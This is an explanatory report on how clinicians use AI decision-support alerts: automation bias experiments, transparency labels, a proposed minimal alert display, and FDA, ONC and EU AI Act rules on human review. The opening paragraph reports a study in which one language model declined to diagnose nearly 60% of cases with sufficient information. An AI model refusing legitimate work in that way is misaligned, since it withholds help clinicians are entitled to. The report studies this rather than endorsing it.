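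Language models often offer a diagnosis when they have too little information. *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026) tested models on psychiatric cases, some of which experts had judged too incomplete for a diagnosis. Most models diagnosed more than 60% of the incomplete cases even when the instructions allowed them to abstain. Gemma-3-27B diagnosed over 90% of them. Mistral-3.1-24B abstained more often, but it also declined to diagnose nearly 60% of the cases that contained enough information. Both models are small by current standards, so these figures may not apply to the strongest ones. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) cites evidence that a medical model can be good at diagnosis but bad at abstaining when it should. It also distinguishes asking for more information from handing the case to a clinician. For a patient with an unexplained fever, a request for the missing blood result may be more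 useful than a yellow light.

### Hiding advice that is likely to be wrong

A tool that can estimate its own reliability could also withhold doubtful advice, an approach called selective prediction. Researchers often evaluate it by assuming that clinicians who receive no advice will decide as they would have without the tool. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption with 259 clinicians in nine American states.

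As in the team's heat-map experiment, the patients had acute respiratory failure and the AI scored each of the three possible causes separately. The clinicians chose the treatments. Some saw every score, while for the others the software replaced the wrong scores with a message that the model "defers to you".

On decisions where the AI was likely to mislead them, clinicians were right 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time when they saw its scores. Hiding the scores recovered part of the loss. But clinicians then failed to give a needed treatment more often than without AI, especially if they had never used AI in their practice. Jabbour and colleagues point out that undertreatment may do more harm than overtreatment in this condition.

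The clinicians may have taken a withheld score to mean the condition was absent, even though they had ticked a box to confirm that it did not mean this. If the screen shows "heart failure: likely" and leaves pneumonia blank, a doctor who has found a convincing cause can easily prescribe the diuretic and forget the antibiotic. A message such as "pneumonia not assessed: decide separately" might help, but it would need testing.

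The filter in this experiment was also far better than any a hospital could buy. The researchers already knew the diagnoses, so they hid every wrong score, and only about 11% of the scores they hid were correct. A real filter would let through wrong scores that the model gave with high confidence, and it would hide more correct ones.

Showing a warning only when the AI is unsure is a milder version of the same idea. Buçinca's team tried this in the meal experiment by adding a confidence figure to the uncertain suggestions. Volunteers who saw the figure did not do significantly better than those who saw only the explanation.

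### When the extra step becomes routine

Prescribers already override many of the warnings that appear when they order drugs, and they could treat a forced question the same way. A doctor who has to answer it ten times a shift may start typing "moderately ill" without thinking. A busy department may ask to have the question switched off.

Experiments on forcing are too short to show how quickly this happens. The meal task took about 15 minutes, and Fogliato's radiologists read their X-rays in two sessions. Neither group could switch the step off and keep the advice. The radiologists' answers still contain some early signs of it. The form asked them to estimate the likelihood of each finding, with a default of 0%, and about three-quarters of the estimates stayed there. Most findings were in fact absent, but Fogliato and colleagues suspect that some radiologists left the default unchanged to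 save time.

Radiologists who answered first also found the AI useful for fewer of the X-rays, 17% compared with 36% for the others. The gap grew from under 10 percentage points for the first five X-rays to as much as 30 for the last five. Those who answered first rated the AI 2.5 out of 7 for speeding up their work, compared with 4.2 from the others, although both groups took about the same time. Staff who feel that a step slows them down will probably press for its removal, even if it adds no time.

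They may have a point when alerts are frequent. The larger Brisbane hospital has about 410 alerts a day, so answering a 15-second question for each one would take about an hour and 40 minutes of staff time daily, most of it on false alarms. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which is about AI-assisted writing, warns that too much friction can increase mental effort and make people perform worse.

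Careful clinicians may still override most alerts, because about four in five are false at Stanford's threshold. A hospital would learn more from comparing how often staff dismiss true and false alerts than from the overall override rate. If they dismiss both equally often, the forced question isn't prompting them to check.

Requiring the step in only a few cases would reduce the burden. Fogliato's team suggests directing radiologists first to the findings where the AI's confidence is lowest, and asking for a written reason when they disagree with a high-confidence AI result on a critical finding. Asking for a reason only when they disagree could backfire, because a tired doctor could accept the advice with one click to avoid writing a paragraph. It would be fairer to ask for the same short note whether the doctor accepts or rejects the advice.

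### Checking the tool instead of each answer

Some critics doubt that any interface can make clinicians check AI output reliably. Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024) argue in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark* that people are poor at sustained vigilance and that health systems should rely less on it. They also propose designs to make vigilance more effective.

Getting clinicians to check AI output becomes harder as the tools improve. AHRQ, the US government's agency for healthcare quality, describes a "vigilance decrement", in which people grow less watchful because errors are rare. An article in BMJ (2026) objects that the "clinician in the loop" approach, borrowed from engineering, gives oversight to people already working at the limits of their time.

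The legal scholar Nicholson Price goes further, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026). He wants hospitals and regulators to give clinicians clear and limited oversight duties for now, supported by training and continued monitoring. In the longer term, he wants regulators to evaluate medical AI as an independent tool that works safely without constant supervision. His strongest example is the poorly funded clinic, where nobody has time to supervise the software and patients may need it most.

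Validation before use and monitoring afterwards can find errors that no individual would notice. If a laboratory changes the units of its kidney results and a risk score becomes inaccurate, each doctor may see one odd alert, while a monthly comparison of alerts with outcomes would show hundreds. A report from a JAMA summit, described by Stanford Medicine (2025), calls for measurement systems like those that track drugs after approval. The comparison with drugs has limits because treatment changes the outcome. If a doctor responds to an alert and the patient recovers, a useful warning may be counted as a false alarm.

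Monitoring also comes too late to help a patient whose breathing rate a nurse has just mistyped. The doctor can find that error at the bedside, whereas an audit might include it only in the next month's average. But interface prompts don't help patients for whom the software raises no alert, because no forced question or traffic light appears on the doctor's phone. The hospital will learn how many emergencies the tool misses only if someone goes back and counts them.

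## What a minimum display should contain

Minimum transparency is the smallest set of facts that lets a clinician with little time decide whether to use, check or ignore a piece of AI advice. If the ward doctor's phone shows only the deterioration score, she can read it in a second, but it gives her no grounds for doubting it. The hospital's full documentation on the software might give her those grounds, but she won't read it in a corridor with a minute to spare.

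There does not seem to be an agreed standard called a "minimum display". Several groups have proposed what developers should disclose about a tool, but most wrote for readers with more time than a busy clinician has.

### Labels, cards and layers

The Model Facts label is the closest to bedside use. Sendak, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users*, trace it to a planning meeting about a model that predicted, at admission, which patients would die in hospital. The team wanted staff to discuss care preferences early with high-risk patients. Someone asked whether the model could also help decide who should go to intensive care.

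The one-page fact sheet in *Prospective and External Evaluation of a Machine Learning Model* warns staff not to use the mortality model to prioritise patients for intensive care. The reason is that an older model rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low risk for death because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that allocated beds by such a score could deny these patients the treatment that had kept their risk low.

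The label that followed also fits on one page. It gives the model's name, location and version, a summary, how the model calculates its score, how it performed in tests, directions for use, and warnings. Under the example label, clinicians should not use the sepsis model after a patient's first episode of sepsis, or in intensive care without further evaluation. Sendak and colleagues want every hospital to have its own version with local results, much as hospitals keep local data on which antibiotics still work. They wrote the label for clinicians who act on a model's output, but say it needs rigorous testing and is not ready for immediate adoption.

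The Duke Institute for Health Innovation (DIHI), where Sendak's team worked, has since expanded the template. DIHI's *Model Facts* (2025) has fields for the action the output should prompt, the settings where it is inappropriate, and the steps taken to ensure fairness from procurement onwards. According to DIHI's *'Model Facts' v2 label for HTI-1 compliance*, the institute added fields to match a US disclosure rule with 31 items. The label now has to be short enough for busy clinicians to read but long enough to meet the disclosure rule.

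The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose supporters include hospitals and software companies, has a longer template called the applied model card. The draft that CHAI (2024) released for comment has fields for intended users, target patients and known risks, as well as funding, security accreditation and reimbursement. It also has fields for test results on usefulness, fairness and safety, with an interpretation of each. The blank template has about 55 entries, so a doctor who spent five seconds on each would need more than four and a half minutes.

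CHAI's draft describes the card's main purpose as transparency, for example during procurement or internal governance. CHAI did not design the card for that doctor, and says its public registry will help health systems' evaluation and decision-making teams find cards. The American Medical Association's guide to reading the cards would suit a physician who is choosing software for her practice and can spend an evening on it.

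Clinicians may not have a model card to read. *Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI*, a European interview study, reports that model cards are not yet widely used and that clinicians lack the time, training and manufacturers' information to check tools themselves. Specialties have begun writing their own templates, such as *AID-RT* for radiotherapy. In the United States, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* proposes removing the federal model card requirements, and the law firm Reed Smith reports that ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility.

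A layered design puts a line or two at the point of care and the rest behind a link. It is meant to serve both clinicians who want a brief explanation and those who want more detail. Clinicians and AI experts favoured this arrangement in a Dutch study, *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Mingels, Piehl and colleagues, 2026). *Redefining digital health interfaces with large language models* describes a prototype whose second layer lets clinicians ask a language model which variables a heart disease risk score uses, which patients its developers studied, or why it gave a particular result.

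Clinicians leave most optional explanations closed, so what the tool shows by default has to be useful on its own. A developer who puts "not tested in patients on dialysis" behind a link has disclosed this limitation, but a doctor treating a dialysis patient will probably never see it.

Layers can also follow the order in which clinicians need the facts. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care (2025) divides its guidance for clinicians into steps before, during and after using an AI tool. Facts that are the same for every patient, such as the software's purpose, mostly suit the first stage, when training can cover them. This leaves room in the alert for facts that vary by patient, which staff are less likely to stop noticing.

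### What clinicians say they need

Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues interviewed ten intensive care and emergency clinicians at a children's hospital in Toronto for *What Clinicians Want* (2019). The intensive care staff imagined an alarm warning of cardiac arrest in a patient who had not worried them, and the emergency staff imagined a high-risk score for a patient who looked well.

All ten wanted to know which patient data had driven the prediction and what the model had missed, such as part of the patient's history. They would accept a less accurate model if they understood why it fell short. They cared about certainty, partly because they already had too many alarms. Similar past cases did not appeal to them when time was short. Tonekaboni and colleagues add that even an influential factor may not be worth displaying. For example, highlighting age is pointless if doctors would do the same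 thing next for a patient of any age.

Mingels and colleagues interviewed eight clinicians and eight AI experts and showed them three descriptions of the same model: a Model Card (a general format designed for developers), a Model Facts label, and a description that followed TRIPOD-AI (a checklist for academic papers). Participants liked the first page of Model Facts best and the Model Card least, but they still wanted the TRIPOD-AI version's details about the patients in the training data. Most of the clinicians wanted to compare their own patients with the ones in that data.

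They also wanted to know how many patients' data the developers had used, because they associated more data with a better model. That is a weak reason to show the number on an alert, because a model trained on a million patients elsewhere can still perform badly on the ward where it is used. A local test would measure its performance there more directly.

Many clinicians admitted that they or their colleagues would not have time to read about a model, and one thought people would hardly look at the references. Eight of the 26 invited clinicians declined for lack of time, so those least likely to read a label probably had little say in what it should contain. Tonekaboni's interviewees were also unusual because most knew machine learning reasonably well.

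*A qualitative research framework for the design of user-centered displays of explanations* found that paediatric intensive care staff wanted different information depending on their role and their knowledge of predictive models. In interviews for *Clinicians' Voice* (Röber, 2025), clinicians worried about how AI tools would fit their workflow and affect their relationships with patients. A single screen cannot resolve those worries, but it can at least show a nurse and a doctor what each should do next.

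### Validation or reasons

Tonekaboni's clinicians repeatedly asked for the factors behind a prediction, which are also the most disputed information to show. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* that current explanation methods can fail in ways that cause problems for decisions about individual patients. They recommend rigorous validation, which tests the model's accuracy both where it was developed and elsewhere, as a more direct way to achieve the goals of explainability. They caution against requiring explainability for clinical use.

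Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* reports a similar argument by Babic and colleagues, who say after-the-fact explanations produce "ersatz understanding". On this view, a doctor who reads the bar chart feels she understands the score better but has learned little about how the model produced it.

The experiments on error detection mostly support the critics of AI explanations. Optometrists accepted more wrong advice when it came with a list of factors, and heat maps did little to stop a biased model from misleading clinicians. If a hospital can afford only one, a local accuracy test would probably prevent more harm than a better explanatory chart.

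Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, defend explanations against criticism. Some of the reasons for providing explanations are unrelated to accuracy. The clinicians in Tonekaboni's study saw them as a way to justify decisions to patients and colleagues. Menon, Abba Omar and colleagues, in *Lessons from Clinical Communications for Explainable AI*, compare explanations to informed consent, in which a physician sets out the risks, benefits and alternatives of a treatment. They argue that an explanation recognises the dignity of the people affected, so it can have value even if it does not change the decision.

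Informed consent is also a good guide to how much a doctor needs to explain. She can tell the man with pneumonia that he is breathing faster than this morning and that she wants to find out why. She doesn't need to explain how the score works. She does need his readings, which are already in the hospital record.

The case for explanations is stronger when a tool recommends something the doctor would not have done. A senior emergency clinician told Tonekaboni's team that staff would be nervous if a model departed from the current protocol and nobody knew why. If software advises stopping a blood thinner without giving a reason, the doctor has nothing to tell the patient and nothing specific to dispute. If it cites a falling platelet count, she can look up the count and repeat the test.

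Validation measures how often the tool is right across many patients, so it cannot replace checking the data for each one. It would not reveal, for example, that today's platelet count belongs to someone else. The useful part of the reason a tool gives is a fact about the patient. A display can show such facts without claiming to reproduce the model's reasoning, and that seems the better use of a small screen.

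### How often such an alert is right

Sensitivity and specificity are standard results in model documentation, but they do not directly answer the doctor's question. Suppose a deterioration alert has a sensitivity of 80%, so it flags 80% of the patients who will deteriorate, and a specificity of 90%, so it stays silent for 90% of those who won't. On a ward where 5% of patients will deteriorate, the figures for every 100 patients are:

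- Five will deteriorate, and the software flags four of them (80% of 5).
- The other 95 will not, and the software flags 9.5 of them (10% of 95).
- Of the 13.5 alerts, four are true, which is about 30%.

The display can therefore show "about 3 in 10 such alerts are right". A doctor who saw only "80% sensitivity, 90% specificity" might reasonably guess that most alerts were right.

The answer also depends on how sick the patients are, even if the software's sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

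| Patients who will deteriorate | True alerts per 100 patients | False alerts per 100 patients | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8 | 9.9 | About 1 in 13 |
| 5% | 4 | 9.5 | About 3 in 10 |
| 20% | 16 | 8 | 2 in 3 |

The area under the curve (AUC), a common summary of accuracy, would be the same in all three rows. It is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who will deteriorate than to one who won't. Sendak and colleagues say that AUC doesn't help a clinician decide how to respond to an alert. The Dutch clinicians also had trouble with it, and one said that a model with an AUC of 0.88 could still be poor for a particular question.

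The doctor can use "3 in 10" as a starting point for her own examination. Suppose she finds the patient comfortable and talking in full sentences, as are 80% of patients with false alerts but only 20% of those with true alerts. Among the 13.5 flagged patients, 7.6 with false alerts and 0.8 with true ones would look this well, so the chance that he will deteriorate has fallen from about 30% to about 10%. She might now ask the nurse to recheck him in an hour instead of calling the emergency team. This calculation assumes that her findings add new information. If the software has already counted his normal breathing rate, she should not count it again.

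Some evidence suggests that accuracy figures change decisions, but none of it separates the figure's effect from other influences. Physicians in Qazi's trial of nudges saw the accuracy rate only with a traffic light, and in the strep throat study the benefit may have come from the tool's advice alone.

A low figure could also do harm if a tired doctor reads "3 in 10" as a reason to ignore the alert. A 30% chance of an emergency is a good reason to check on the patient, so the display should name the emergency as well as the odds. The figure describes only patients who trigger an alert, so staff have to learn separately that the software in this example misses one in five of the patients who deteriorate.

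### Other candidates for the screen

Intended use matters because clinicians do apply models to the wrong question. Mingels and colleagues describe INFLUENCE, a Dutch tool that estimates the risk of breast cancer returning after curative treatment. People used it to guide decisions about the first treatment and got inadequate recommendations. The case doesn't show that a warning would have prevented this, and Mingels's participants expected clinicians to skip or forget disclaimers. A precise title may work better, such as "Risk of needing intensive care within 18 hours" instead of "deterioration score", which leaves the doctor to guess what the number predicts.

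A warning about patients outside the tested group is most useful when it appears only for those patients. Software can compare a patient's age or ward with the tool's limits and show nothing if the patient falls within them. Some of the AI experts in the Dutch study wanted to go further and block predictions for patients outside those limits. Clinicians disagreed. One pointed out that some people of 72 function better than others in their 60s, and thought that doctors should judge who fits the limits. Others expected to tire of pop-ups. Mingels and colleagues found little research on how to help clinicians act on a model's known data limits in real time, so the case for this warning rests on plausibility.

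The evidence is mixed on whether to show the model's uncertainty about an individual patient, because low confidence scores encouraged caution but high ones encouraged over-reliance. Clinicians in Tonekaboni's study suggested showing only the results the model was very certain about. That would reduce alarms but also hide some true emergencies.

*Before the Clinic* (Bakumenko, Masino and Hoelscher, 2025) distinguishes between predictions that are uncertain because the patient's condition is hard to predict and those that are uncertain because the model's data included too few similar patients. A display could make the same distinction, which a bare "62% certain" does not. In the first case more tests may help, while in the second the doctor should give the model less weight. A note such as "Few dialysis patients in the test data" identifies the problem and takes about as long to read as a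 percentage.

Missing or old data deserves more attention than it gets. A newly recalculated score can still rest on a breathing rate that a nurse recorded four hours ago. If the display shows the time of the reading, the doctor knows what to repeat. Bakumenko and colleagues propose that developers decide in advance what the software does when data are missing. For example, a model that normally combines clinical notes with vital signs could fall back on the vital signs alone. They say this planning does not replace studies with users. Neither they nor Tonekaboni, in the interviews, measured whether a note about missing data changes what clinicians do.

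Of the items on the display, the suggested action has the clearest evidence of changing decisions, for better and for worse. The optometrists in the glaucoma study made more correct referrals with the AI's recommendations than alone, but they also accepted most of its wrong recommendations. The safest suggestion is therefore one that does little harm when the alert is false. "Examine him and count his breaths" takes a few minutes and may reveal a bad reading, while "give 500 ml of fluid" could injure a patient with a failing heart. The first suggestion also tells nurses what they need to do about a score, as the Brisbane nurses requested.

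### A possible screen

With these items, the alert for the man with pneumonia might read:

> He may need intensive care or the emergency team within 18 hours.
> About 3 in 10 such alerts on this ward are right.
> At 14:10 his breathing rate was 28 and his heart rate was 104. He has had no blood results since yesterday.
> See him now and count his breaths.

These lines take about 11 seconds to read at a typical speed. If he were on dialysis and the developers had tested the tool on few such patients, the screen would include a fifth line about that limitation. Like Stanford's alert, the screen leaves out the raw score. It also leaves out the bar chart, which could be available through a link.

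Choosing which readings to show involves a compromise. Picking the most influential of 31 inputs would require the same kind of calculation as a factor list, and could make a wrong alert seem justified in the same way. A fixed set of vital signs avoids this problem but will sometimes omit the reading that triggered the alert. Showing any reading more than a few hours old, whatever its influence, would at least direct the doctor to the data that most need checking.

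Menon and colleagues warn that rules about explanations can lead to bare-minimum compliance, and advise policymakers to ask for evidence. The second line of the screen is the easiest to fill with a misleading number, because a vendor could copy a flattering figure from a hospital with sicker patients. The hospital using the tool can calculate its own figure instead. If staff reviewed 200 recent alerts and found that 60 were right, the estimate would be 30%, give or take about six percentage points. That is precise enough to display "about 3 in 10", provided the reviewers also look for patients who stayed well only because someone responded to the alert.

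## What the rules expect clinicians to review

A hospital would be choosing to put those four lines on an alert, since American and European rules call for other information. Several of these rules are based on the assumption that a clinician will review that information before deciding. In the United States, that assumption helps determine which software is not regulated as a medical device.

### The American exemption

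In 2016, Congress added section 520(o)(1)(E) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The section removes some decision support software from the legal definition of a device, so its developer does not need clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell it. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's current guidance, lists four criteria, and software must meet all of them:

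1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. Its purpose includes letting that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

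The first criterion excludes every tool that analyzes X-rays, scans or photographs of skin, even if it explains its results well. The exemption also requires the reader to be a professional, so software that advises patients directly remains a device.

Criterion 4 makes much of the safety argument for explanations part of the law, but it applies to what the developer intends. A developer can meet it by making the basis for a recommendation available, whether or not clinicians read it. FDA recommends providing the tool's purpose and intended users, the data it needs, a plain account of how the developers built and tested it, and relevant facts about the patient, including any missing data. The first three can go in "the software or labeling", so a manual is enough. Only the facts about the patient have to appear with the advice.

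One of FDA's examples is software that compares a kidney failure patient's record with practice guidelines and lists treatment options. It shows the doctor how the patient's details match the guidelines and whether any data were missing. FDA counts this software as exempt partly because it expects the doctor to have "sufficient time and training" to understand the guidelines, but the developer does not have to show that the doctor has the time. FDA says developers may need to do usability testing "in some cases", and the guidance is not binding.

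The law lets the health secretary end the exemption for a particular software function if the secretary finds that it would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. The secretary must seek public comment before issuing an order to do so.

### Automation bias in the 2022 guidance

FDA's September 2022 guidance used automation bias to decide which software met Criterion 3. The consultancy Innolitics reproduces the wording in its transcript, *FDA Guidance Clinical Decision Support Software*. FDA reasoned that clinicians are more likely to accept a single answer than one option from a list, and that automation bias increases in urgent situations because they have too little time to consider other information. Software failed the criterion if it gave one specific answer or supported a time-critical decision. FDA also treated a risk score for a specific condition as a specific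 answer, so most of the scores a hospital might use counted as devices.

Within weeks, the law firm King & Spalding argued in *FDA's Final Clinical Decision Support Guidance* (2022) that FDA had added conditions to the third criterion that Congress never wrote. The objection has some force, since Criterion 3 mentions neither urgency nor the number of options. Urgency fits more naturally under Criterion 4, because independently reviewing the basis of advice takes time. FDA had already made that point under Criterion 4 as well, writing that a professional facing a time-sensitive decision is "unlikely to have sufficient time" for the review.

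Spitzer's experiment also seems to weaken the case for the FDA's preference for lists, because radiologists followed wrong advice most often when it came as a list.

### What changed in January 2026

FDA revised the guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), FDA commissioner Marty Makary presented the revision as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". Covington, a law firm, does not consider it a fundamental deregulatory shift.

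The revision removed urgency from the interpretation of Criterion 3, though National Law Review noticed that at least one passage still linked the two, perhaps by oversight. In a March presentation, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, FDA officials Faruq and Deoras (2026) confirmed that urgency now counts under Criterion 4. The passage on automation bias also moved to Criterion 4, without the sentence about single answers.

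The larger change is that FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements for software that gives one answer, if only one answer is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Such software still fails Criterion 3 and remains a device. The table compares the two versions.

| Software | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked list of treatments for an irregular heart rhythm | Exempt if the clinician can review the basis | Same |
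| Risk of a future heart attack or similar event | Device | Device, but FDA does not intend to enforce the requirements |
| The same risk over the next 24 hours | Device | Device under active oversight |
| Sepsis alert | Device | Device under active oversight |

The second row applies when the software uses ordinary data such as weight, smoking and blood pressure. Software that recommends a particular antibiotic from a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotics is treated the same way. National Law Review points out that FDA has not explained how it will judge whether an answer is the only appropriate one.

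Covington's description is fair for urgent alerts, where little has changed, but it seems less accurate for less urgent predictions. In practice, the developer of a long-term risk score can now avoid FDA review by giving clinicians the means to review the score themselves, so it matters more whether clinicians do.

The ward doctor's alert stays under FDA's oversight because the guidance lists as devices both sepsis alarms and software that uses hourly oxygen and heart rate readings to warn of deterioration. The developer cannot change that by adding a bar chart to the alert. FDA has in effect accepted that a doctor who has only a minute will not review the basis of the score.

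But FDA's test depends on how urgent the decision is, not how busy the clinician is. Choosing a drug for high blood pressure is rarely urgent, so software that lists the options can be exempt. A family doctor with a full waiting room may still spend no more time on the software's reasons than the ward doctor spends on her chart. The footnote to FDA's passage on automation bias cites only a 2004 aerospace conference paper on time-critical decision support. More recent research on clinicians could help FDA decide how much time a review takes and which clinicians have that time.

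### Labels in the record system

A second American rule, HTI-1 (2024), covered many predictive tools whether or not the FDA regulated them. It was issued by the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which certifies electronic record systems, and it made developers of certified systems disclose facts about the predictive tools they supplied. Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians used certified technology. Certification is voluntary, but providers need certified systems to earn some Medicare payments and avoid payment cuts.

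According to DLA Piper's *HHS finalizes significant changes to the ONC Health IT Certification Program* (2023), the definition of a predictive tool included software that learned relationships from training data and used them to produce a prediction, classification or recommendation, whatever the level of risk. A model predicting missed appointments could fall under the same disclosure rule as one predicting sepsis.

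The required facts, which ONC called "source attributes", included the tool's developer and funding, its intended use, uses outside its scope, and descriptions of its training and test data. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) gives a deadline of 31 December 2024 and explains that users had to be able to read the facts in plain language, either on the screen, in a further layer or through a link. A developer could therefore comply without putting any of them on the alert itself.

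The duty fell on the company that supplied the tool as part of its certified product. ONC's *Decision support interventions* says this applied even if another company had built the tool. A hospital could then look in one place for facts about a model bought through its record system.

The intended reader was less obvious. HIMSS refers to "end users", which suggests clinicians, but the regulation text in ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025) also provides for a limited set of identified users to choose which tools to activate. In many hospitals, those users are probably informatics staff.

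### The repeal of the disclosure duties

In December 2025, ONC proposed a further rule, HTI-5, to remove these duties and many unrelated requirements for record systems. The proposal received more than 6,400 public comments, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* (2026). The American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the decision support requirements unchanged.

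ONC published the final rule on 28 October 2026. It removed 14 certification criteria instead of the 34 originally planned, but kept the planned cuts to AI disclosure. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026) reports that the rule takes effect on 28 December 2026 and ends the requirements to support source attributes and to let users access and modify them. Developers also no longer have to meet the risk management requirements for predictive tools.

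Certified developers previously had to test the usability of some functions in their finished products and report the results. They will now only have to attest that they followed a safety-focused design process.

ONC says it wants to relieve developers of burdens that take resources from innovation. The health department estimates that the whole rule will save more than $1.5 billion, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026). ONC also cited developers' reports that most clinical users engage little with the information. Low engagement is a good reason not to expect a doctor to read 31 items during a ward round, but a weaker reason to stop requiring the information at all, because the people who choose and monitor a hospital's software may need it even if doctors never open it.

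ONC has treated clinicians' lack of engagement as a reason to end a disclosure duty, while FDA, which is part of the same government department, continues to exempt software on the basis that clinicians can review how it reached its advice. These positions are compatible if clinicians ignore general facts about a tool but read the reasons for a particular recommendation. Neither agency requires developers to find out whether clinicians do this.

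Developers may keep publishing the information. Those that want FDA's exemption still have a reason to describe their data and testing, and FDA's requirements for devices still apply. Legal 500's *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) advises hospitals to review their contracts, since many features will now depend on what customers negotiate. A large hospital group can probably insist on test results for patients like its own, but a small rural hospital may have to accept what the vendor offers.

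### Oversight under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the companies that develop "high-risk" systems (providers) and the organisations that use them (deployers). According to *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI* (Ankolekar, 2026), many clinical tools will be high-risk, especially those regulated as medical device software.

Article 13 requires the provider to give the hospital clear instructions for use that cover the system's purpose, accuracy and known limitations, and include information to help staff interpret its output. The hospital receives these instructions before staff start using the system, so a doctor may know their contents only through training.

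Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it during use can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of their own tendency to rely too much on the system, which the article calls automation bias. Under Article 26, the hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Time is not on that list, although a hospital could reasonably treat it as part of support.

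Suppose a hospital buys software that flags possible strokes on brain scans. Its developer supplies accuracy figures and warns that the software performs poorly on blurred images. The hospital trains its radiologists and gives them authority to reject the software's results. This could satisfy Articles 13 and 14 even if the radiologists approve every flag in two seconds, because neither article requires a trial showing that overseers notice errors.

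Article 86 entitles patients to a clear explanation of the AI's role in certain decisions and of the main elements of those decisions. The hospital must provide this explanation if a decision has a legal or similarly significant effect that the patient considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act is narrower than the broad right to explanations of medical recommendations that Ankolekar describes. It applies only to systems listed in Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes emergency patient triage and decisions about eligibility for public healthcare. It doesn't cover tools that are high-risk only because they are medical devices, as most tools that read scans are. A man with chest pain may therefore be able to demand an explanation if triage software puts him at the back of the queue, but Article 86 probably gives him no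 such right if an X-ray tool misses his tumour.

The start date for the high-risk duties depends on the same division. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law amending the Act, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses such as emergency triage. They begin on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need independent assessment under EU safety law. This second group includes most diagnostic and treatment software, because EU device rules generally require such an assessment. The ward doctor's deterioration score would probably fall into this group too.

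Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, covers decisions based solely on automated processing and may also give patients a claim to an explanation. Ankolekar points out that a clinician usually makes the final decision, so Article 22 may not apply, and the human oversight meant to protect patients paradoxically weakens their claim. If the clinician merely approved the software's answer, the patient could lose that claim without getting a real review.

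### Principles from three device regulators

In June 2024, FDA, Health Canada and the British device regulator, the MHRA, published *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*. Its voluntary principles apply to software regulated as a device, so they cover tools that don't qualify for FDA's exemption.

The three regulators ask manufacturers to consider what information patients and hospital managers need, as well as clinicians. Manufacturers should explain the device's purpose, performance and limitations, and its logic where available. The regulators also recommend putting information in the interface at the point where someone needs it, and involving users in the design.

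This advice suits a busy clinician better than the older idea of a complete manual. FDA's 2026 guidance on exempt software similarly recommends that developers avoid information overload and put the most relevant facts first, which the 2022 version did not. A short alert with a link to further details would fit both this advice and the 2026 guidance, but a manufacturer could follow either one and still choose the wrong facts for the first screen.

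### Who has to read what

| Rule | Who supplies the information | Intended reader | When | Must anyone test that they read it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US exemption, Criterion 4 | Developer | Health professional | Before deciding about a patient | No, though some developers "may need" usability testing |
| HTI-1, until 28 December 2026 | Developer of the certified record system | Users of the tool | On the screen or through a link | No |
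| AI Act, Article 13 | Provider | Hospital | With the system | No |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Provider, through the design | Staff who oversee the system | During use | No |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Hospital | Affected person | After the decision | No |
| 2024 principles | Manufacturer | Clinicians, patients and others | When they need it | No, though the principles recommend involving users |

Only Criterion 4 and Article 14 depend directly on a clinician's review at the moment of decision. The evidence gives little reason to assume that this review will catch mistakes, because clinicians often don't open explanations and, when they do read them, can find wrong advice more convincing. The errors made by the trained physicians in Qazi's study suggest that the awareness of automation bias required by Article 14 is not enough either.

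Regulators still have good reasons to leave the final judgement to clinicians. FDA expects clinicians to combine the software's recommendation with other information they have about the patient. A clinician may know that the patient stopped taking his blood thinner yesterday, which helps even if she never reads an explanation. Article 14 requires human oversight for a different reason, to reduce the risks that remain after a provider has met the Act's other requirements.
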